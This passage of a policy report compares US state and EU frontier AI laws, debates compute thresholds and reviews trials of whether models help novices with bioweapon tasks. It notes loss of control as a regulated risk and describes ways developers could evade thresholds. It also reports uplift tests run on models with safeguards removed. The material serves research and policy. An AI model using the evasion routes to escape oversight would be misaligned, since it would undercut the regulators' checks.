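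Political bargaining helped set the revenue threshold. The bill's supporters raised it from $100 million to $500 million "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. For the same reason, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limited some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic, a developer the law would cover, supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry associations, opposed it.

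The amendments also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition will apply to them, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A count of operations is simple and developers can estimate it before training, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities before it exists.

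### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was originally tougher than California's SB 53 but is now a close copy of it. According to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the governor signed the Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original text. The new text drops the 2025 bill's duty to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and uses the same compute threshold, revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53.

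Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Penalties rise from up to $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write rules, including ones that require more reporting. Large developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts but not the model's safety, so the requirement is a form of registration rather than licensing.

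New York's law is weaker on whistleblower protections. CSIS found that lawmakers removed them from an early version of RAISE, and called this a missed opportunity.

New York also copied California's thresholds, but only some of its reasons for them. S. 8828, formally the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), opens with ten findings, many of them almost word for word from SB 53. It omits the passage about sparing smaller companies and the statement that smaller models may need a law later. It also leaves hacking, biological attacks and loss of control out of its finding on catastrophic risks, although its definitions cover all three. Illinois enacted no findings.

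The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to the technology news site MeriTalk (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has detailed rules on who can do the audit. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies away. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

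The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to test the model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer that follows a weak framework should pass. The audit can still reveal whether the developer ran the tests it promised and whether its safety managers had any real authority, neither of which outsiders can learn from a published policy.

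Illinois's law resembles New York's in most other respects. Both have the same penalties, a register of large developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. (CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text sets it at 72 hours.) Unlike New York's law, Illinois's protects whistleblowers.

Neither law is in force yet. RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois disclosure statement and whistleblower rules begin the same day, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have together created "a de facto national compliance standard". That seems right, because the core definitions match and a company that meets the strictest version of each duty will satisfy all three states.

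### The vetoed SB 1047

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone well beyond disclosure (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of over $10 million. The bill had no revenue test, so a start-up that trained such a model would have had the same duties as Google.

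Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The term covered CBRN weapons that caused mass casualties. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a lightly supervised model, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Finally, it included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, an open-ended category that SB 53 lacks. The cyberattack clause also applied when a model gave a human precise instructions for an attack, whereas SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful supervision.

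Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. These were the main duties. Before release, it would have had to test the model and record enough detail for others to repeat the tests. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Yearly audits would have started in 2026. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The reporting duty was also wider, since a developer would have had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

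The maximum penalties rose with the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of that cost, and up to 30% for later violations. If the computing power cost $100 million, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages, punitive damages and court orders, so a court could have stopped a dangerous release.

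SB 1047 comes much closer than SB 53 to the kind of regulation Shavell's model supports, because it required care as well as paperwork. The central dispute was whether the burden was too heavy. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. CSIS disagrees, reporting that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

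### The EU AI Act

The European Union's threshold is lower and less rigid. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities. The law presumes that it has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. It can amend the threshold as technology changes, a power that no American state has given its regulators.

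A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that its model will reach it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider can then argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. According to the Commission's guidance on the Act, it can consider a model's tested abilities, number of users and access to tools when deciding whether to designate another model. A small model with many users could therefore be regulated in the EU even though no American frontier law would cover it.

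The Act's definition of systemic risk, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. These risks must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely available or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

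Weapons are still prominent among the EU's reasons. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists CBRN risks, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", alongside offensive hacking and loss of control. Its wording closely resembles the definition in Executive Order 14110. CSIS doubts that the EU or the US simply copied the other, and points out that many of the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on both sets of rules.

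Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which is voluntary, sets out specific measures that its signatories commit to. The Code singles out four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

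The American frontier laws don't cover manipulation. In the United States, a company whose model misled people on a large scale would mainly have to worry about consumer-protection suits. In Europe, a signatory has to look for the risk of large-scale manipulation before release, alongside weapons risks.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents show the same breadth. As CSIS describes them, a signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for the death of even one person, and fifteen for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In California, by contrast, a death that followed from a chatbot's bad advice would not be a critical safety incident unless it involved stolen weights, loss of control or a catastrophe.

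The Code also requires outside evaluation unless a provider's model is similar to one already considered safe or the provider can't find suitable experts. Companies argued that the requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the Code's work on technical safeguards, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". Illinois requires a compliance audit without these exceptions, but the Code is more demanding in that its evaluators examine the model itself.

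### The laws side by side

| | Trigger | Risks covered | Harm level | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Expert-level CBRN help; cyberattacks and certain crimes by an unsupervised model; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | All: basic release report, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
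| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | As California, but 72 hours for incidents, a register of large developers and no whistleblower rules | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only. Department of Financial Services for the register |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | As California, but 72 hours for incidents, a register of large developers and a yearly outside audit | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only. State emergency agency for the register |
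| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing cost; also some costly fine-tuning | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a lightly supervised model; comparable grave harms | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and crimes, alternatively $500 million in damage | Reasonable care, shutdown ability, testing, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk; customer checks by computing clusters | Attorney general |
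| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No fixed number | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | European Commission |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so the European law covers many more models. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three comes from Anthropic or Google, so the list is probably incomplete. SB 53 won't do much to fill the gaps, because it doesn't require developers to state a model's training compute in the reports they publish at release.

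## Whether training compute tracks dangerous ability

The frontier laws in Europe and the United States all decide which models they cover by counting the arithmetic operations used in training, as a proxy for dangerous ability. This count predicts the overall ability of large general-purpose models fairly well, but it predicts danger less well, especially for specialised biological models.

### Why lawmakers count operations

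A developer has to buy or rent chips before it trains a model, so it can estimate in advance how many operations training will take and whether a law will apply. If it rents the chips, their owner can check the total without seeing the model or its training data. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small companies and universities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) adds that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less computation usually gets a weaker model.

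*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as many operations as training GPT-2. Belfield argues that at this scale, governments can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. He accepts that this argument would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, if better algorithms made training far cheaper, or if developers learned to spread a training run across many sites.

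The link between computation and ability rests on *scaling laws*, regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes. They measure a model's *loss*, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. As training compute *C* rises, loss falls along a smooth curve, roughly of the form

*L* = *L*₀ + *a* × *C*^(−*b*).

Here *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to their results. If *b* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would cut the remaining removable loss by about 11%.

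Low loss doesn't guarantee that a model can give practical help to someone who wants to make a weapon. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) say only that lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that particular abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. A scaling law can therefore forecast the next model's loss, but not when a model will first be able to explain why a novice's bacterial culture keeps dying.

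The curve gives no reason to set a threshold at 10^26 either. Pistillo and colleagues note that 10^26 was about five times GPT-4's training compute, and that no known model exceeded it when they wrote. The European threshold of 10^25 was low enough to include GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Lawmakers based both thresholds on the largest models of the day, without any measurement of where danger begins.

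### Estimating a model's training compute

When a developer doesn't publish its training compute, outsiders can often estimate it with a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, the small units of text in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

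The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's database lists the same figure. Llama 3.1's training compute is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the Californian one.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at full speed for a week, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about 20 weeks to train Llama 3.1 and a full year to reach 10^26 operations. Real chips run below full speed, so they would take longer. A cloud company would likely notice a customer who rented that many chips for that long.

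Developers still have no standard way to count training compute. Heim and Koessler don't think this matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold each year, which soon makes small differences in counting method irrelevant. Those differences may still matter a good deal to a company whose model is just below a regulatory threshold.

### The dispute over thresholds

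Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. Under their scheme, the developer of a model that crosses the threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results would then determine which safeguards the model needs. They call compute a crude proxy for ability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm, so they would let a developer drop any precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Pistillo and colleagues largely agree and want regulators to be able to move the threshold.

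The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of Cohere, a language model developer. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a summary of her argument for policymakers, lists many ways to improve a model without a larger training run, such as removing duplicates from the data or letting the model use outside tools. It also argues that risk depends on factors that training compute doesn't measure, including what the training data contains and where people use the model. A fixed threshold may therefore tempt developers to stay just below it, and may distract regulators from harm that smaller models already cause.

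Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. He asked whether the state should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" (quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*). In Europe, the think tank CERRE (2025) has criticised the AI Act's thresholds for relying on a single number, when the Act's original rules depended on how people use a system.

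Cohere points out that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many. Llama also took about a fifth of the computation to train. Falcon was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama was also the newer model, and both are below the European threshold.

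Training compute and ability are more closely related among models of similar efficiency, according to Epoch AI's data. When a company keeps a model's training compute secret, Epoch's researchers estimate it from the model's scores on standard tests. When they tried this on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and usually by no more than a factor of five. The estimates could not have been this accurate if ability had little to do with compute. But the researchers used only models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family and left out "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The relationship seems to hold among models built in similar ways and to shift when methods improve.

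Ability is also a loose guide to danger. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 includes three video generators, OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, which would be of little use to someone trying to grow a pathogen. The link is weaker still for consumer harm. Transformer defends thresholds but concedes that they are poorly suited to problems such as racial bias and sexual images made without consent.

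Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to select models for further testing. This answers much of her criticism, because if a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer only has to do some testing and paperwork. It doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody has to test. The case for a compute threshold therefore depends on how often dangerous models fall below it.

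### How many models cross the lines

Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 includes 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Two exceed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at an estimated 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI rates nine of the 33 entries as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 10^25. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but a later version of the list, which CSIS cited in May 2026, had GPT-4.5 above 10^26 and no longer had Claude Opus 4 above that level.

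To check training compute, outsiders need records that only the developer or its chip supplier has. The laws therefore rely on companies to declare that they are covered. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and few concluded that it did.

The number of covered models should rise quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that developers would spend 30% to 40% of it on training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Brackets show their 90% ranges.

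| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list, mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| Kumar and Manning's median, end of 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| Kumar and Manning's median, end of 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual counts all fell within its ranges. This was a weak test because they had built the model using data from the same years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528.

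In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26, well short of either forecast. Secrecy probably explains much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at least one of its models had very likely passed 10^26 by then.

A regulator could keep the number of new models covered each year steady by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run's compute would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. These yearly counts aren't comparable with the figure of 165, which is a running total that includes models released years earlier. Kumar and Manning's median estimates imply roughly 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028 and 34 above 10^26, so a relative threshold would reduce the number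 of new models covered that year by a half to two-thirds.

A relative threshold suits a regulator with limited staff, but it works badly for weapons risk. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, or about tenfold in eighteen months. After that, a newcomer could train a model as large as today's biggest without being covered. If today's biggest model can help a novice make a pathogen, the newcomer's probably can too.

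*Effective compute* would adjust a model's training compute for better algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation. For example, a law might set its threshold at 10^25 operations "of 2023 quality", and a model trained with methods twice as efficient would cross it with half as many actual operations. Pistillo and colleagues report that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The result depends on which performance test is used, and a company couldn't work it out from its chip records.

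### How developers get more from less training

In the years since 2023, developers have found several ways to make a model more capable without a matching rise in the count.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the standard example of training with less compute. Its V2 model took about 10^24 operations to train, but Epoch AI would have estimated 4.6 × 10^24 from its test scores. V2's successor, V3, uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *N* in the formula counts only the parameters in use, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, which Bommasani and colleagues named in 2025 among the world's frontier models. The European Commission could designate such a model anyway, but the American state laws have no way to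 cover it.

*Distillation* means training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to generate 5 trillion tokens, then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them. Training the small model takes 9 × 10^23 operations. Under the preamble to the EU AI Act, the computation used to generate synthetic data also counts. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data adds 4 × 10^24 operations. The total of 4.9 × 10^24 is still less than half the European threshold, yet the small model may inherit much of the larger one's knowledge, including anything dangerous in it.

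Training after the main run can also improve a model out of proportion to the compute it uses. Heim and Koessler report that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to a model's compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, while improvements made after the main run can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, even though its official count would barely rise. In 2024 they advised regulators to ignore this extra compute because it was small and no scaling law covered it. California and the EU count it, which looks wiser now that developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

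Pistillo and colleagues suggest a safety margin instead. They put the possible gain at up to 30 times, so a regulator worried about the abilities typical of models trained with 10^26 operations would have to start scrutinizing models at about 3.3 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with almost exactly that much compute, but a threshold that low would also cover many harmless models and their smaller developers. Pistillo and colleagues would accept a lower threshold for open-weight models in particular, because their release is irreversible.

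Computation at the time of use is the hardest kind to fit into a threshold. A reasoning model can solve harder problems by working on them for longer, and none of that work appears in its training count. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from their test scores. Transformer suggests adding computation at the time of use to the count, but the amounts involved make this difficult. If a 400-billion-parameter model produces 100,000 tokens while thinking about one question, it performs about 8 × 10^16 operations, around two-billionths of the number used to train Llama 3.1. Counting one dangerous conversation would therefore barely change the total. Adding up all users' conversations would produce a larger number, but it would measure how much people use the model.

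These methods interfere least with the threshold's original purpose, which was to catch a dangerous ability when it first appeared. The companies with the largest training runs use the same methods, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. The threshold is less useful afterwards, as the ability spreads to cheaper models. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The result doesn't show how many operations Z.ai used to train the model, but it suggests that after testers find a dangerous ability in a frontier model, governments may have little more than half a year before anyone can download a model with similar ability.

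### Biological models

Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, a thousandth of its general threshold of 10^26. These models are trained on genetic and protein sequences, and scientists use them to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. Pistillo and colleagues explain that biological models need much less computation than general-purpose ones and that many people fear their misuse in weapons. The general threshold would have missed them all, since Epoch AI searched for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

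Some biological models exceed 10^23 operations. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 times the threshold. Yet its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, to make the model less useful for designing such viruses. A much smaller model trained only on those genomes could be more dangerous, but its developers would not have had to report it.

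Size may be a poor guide to hazard in biology. Scaling laws for language models describe general skill at predicting text, and a chatbot that improves at everything will probably improve at microbiology too. A biological model is narrower, and its danger depends heavily on which organisms are in the data and what the model can do with them. Pistillo and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which transformed the prediction of protein shapes after a few weeks of training on 16 specialised chips. Even if each chip ran as fast as an A100, the 16 would perform fewer than 10^22 operations in three weeks, less than a tenth of the biological threshold. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that small design tools of this general kind might one day help someone create pathogens worse than any seen so far.

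The order's wording also left a gap, because its lower threshold applied only to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". Pistillo and colleagues point out that a developer could have trained a model on every known protein sequence, mixed in a larger amount of ordinary text, and stayed exempt up to 10^26. An inspector would have had trouble proving the mixture, because verifying training data is much harder than counting chips.

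The biological threshold lapsed with the order, and California, New York and Illinois did not copy it, so their laws do not cover a specialised biological model, however dangerous it is. Newsom's warning about small, specialised models is strongest for biological ones, and it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

### Other ways to choose what to regulate

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers by whether they measure the developer, the cost of the model, its abilities or its effect on the public. They advise matching the trigger to the purpose of the law, and then asking how early and how easily anyone can measure it and whether outsiders can check the result.

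A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares start-ups, but revenue measures a company's ability to bear the burden of regulation and is almost no guide to its models. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of all general measures of company size. DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model. A headcount threshold might exclude Anthropic or OpenAI but include a huge manufacturer that was only experimenting with AI.

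Spending on AI research would be a better fit, because it leaves out the rest of a company's business. It would include the cost of reinforcement learning and of experiments that make training cheaper, both of which a count of operations can miss. But a rule would have to define research spending, and a spending threshold would go out of date as quickly as a compute threshold. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at close to $40 billion a year by late 2026. A $1 billion threshold would have exempted Anthropic in 2023 and would be far too low to single it out by late 2026.

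A law can also regulate the developer as a whole, which is called *entity-based regulation*. Once a company crossed some threshold, its duties would cover everything it built, including small distilled models and systems it never released. The company couldn't escape those duties by splitting a large model into several smaller ones and combining their answers, which Pistillo and colleagues mention as a way around compute thresholds. SB 53 is already partly entity-based, since its safety framework is a duty of the large developer and its whistleblower rules cover the company's smaller models. This approach adds paperwork for harmless products and doesn't protect against a dangerous model from a company below the threshold.

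The number of users is a natural trigger for consumer-harm rules. The EU AI Act already treats 10,000 registered business users in the EU as a sign of high impact. Researchers working for the Commission have proposed going further by using a model's reach as a measure of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. They note that most companies already track their users. The number is nearly useless for weapons risk, because one user is enough to cause the harm, and nobody can count users before release or track who downloads an open-weight model.

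In principle, a regulator can cover an efficient small model by designating it. In the EU, an independent scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model below the 10^25 threshold that warrants attention. But officials still need to find such models and defend each decision, and developers can't be sure in advance whether they will be covered. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the EU's AI Office has called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" and has looked for an equally easy-to-use replacement. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends keeping the threshold but reviewing it regularly. It also proposes that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources to a training run, so that officials have time to prepare.

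Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what the laws are meant to prevent. But developers can't use them to find out before training whether they will be covered, and experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust. Running the tests also takes skilled staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's power to demand access to frontier models took effect in August 2026. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide that year, roughly one per employee, whereas without any threshold the unit would face thousands.

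Transformer argues that requiring tests for every new model would ruin many start-ups, and that most of the testing effort would go to models that obviously pose no danger. It prefers a compromise from some versions of SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than a set amount of compute and any model with similar abilities. The abilities criterion would cover a model like R1 if somebody tested it.

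## Experiments on whether models help novices with weapons

A model that answers expert questions about pathogens might still not help a novice much, because the novice may not know what to ask or may lack the skill to act on the answer. The case for frontier rules depends on whether novices with a model get further than novices with only a search engine. Researchers have tested this in controlled experiments, mostly on biological weapons. Most found no statistically significant effect, but many had few participants, and the models they used soon became outdated.

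### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and assign them at random to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use a model. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able people all end up in one group. Everyone does the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had a model. This *blinding* matters because experts who expect models to help might score the assisted work more generously.

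The difference between the groups' scores is the estimate of uplift, since help that a novice could have found online raises both groups' scores.

No trial can let its participants build a weapon, so each one measures a substitute. In a planning trial, participants write out how they would carry out an attack, which mostly tests knowledge that can be written down. In a laboratory trial, they do safe tasks that call for similar skills. These tasks also require *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill gained through repetition, such as noticing that an experiment looks wrong before any instrument confirms it.

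### Written plans

RAND, an American research institute, published an early trial in January 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). It compared plans that teams had written with and without chatbots, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Fifteen teams of three people each planned one of four attacks (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). All the teams had internet access, and for each attack, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot.

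*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives the p-value of RAND's result as 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one RAND found about 64% of the time. RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thinks this may overstate the result, since the teams only wrote plans. The outcome also depended heavily on who was in each small team, as RAND's researchers acknowledged in a passage quoted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*.

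OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, published the same month. The trial involved 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants answered questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, and blinded experts scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25.

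Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. Researchers who test many outcomes will probably find a difference by chance, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each one. OpenAI reported that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that. It also warned that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

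The students were closer to novices, but they used the ordinary version of GPT-4, which refused some requests. About 10% of their conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% for the experts, who had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The safeguards may therefore partly explain the students' smaller gain. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest, because far more capable models have replaced the ones tested.

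Anthropic reported a much larger effect in May 2025, in the system card (a published report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who also had the stronger Opus 4. Anthropic had removed the models' safeguards for the trial.

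Participants who used Opus 4 scored on average about 2.5 times as high as those who did not, though every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic's threat analysis treated a multiple of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and a multiple of five or more as a significant additional risk. The result was below the 2.8 limit, but so close to it that the company could not rule out serious danger. Partly because of this trial, Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, a step it described as "precautionary and provisional" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

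Ratios like these depend heavily on the control group's score. If the control group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the acceptable limit. A five-point change could easily happen by chance in groups of ten or fewer. No result in this trial could have reached the upper limit of five, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the control group's 25%.

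Few developers ran such trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed Anthropic's trial and none from the six other developers it covered. It did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial.

### From the computer to the laboratory

Two trials published in February 2026 used models of the same generation but got very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on eight sets of biology problems entirely at a computer. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

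A novice can do well on many such problems by passing on the model's answer, but that is not possible at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of work in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (programs that block dangerous requests) switched off.

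The participants had five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory methods, and had to work out for themselves which supplies to use. The main measure, which the researchers had fixed in advance, was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

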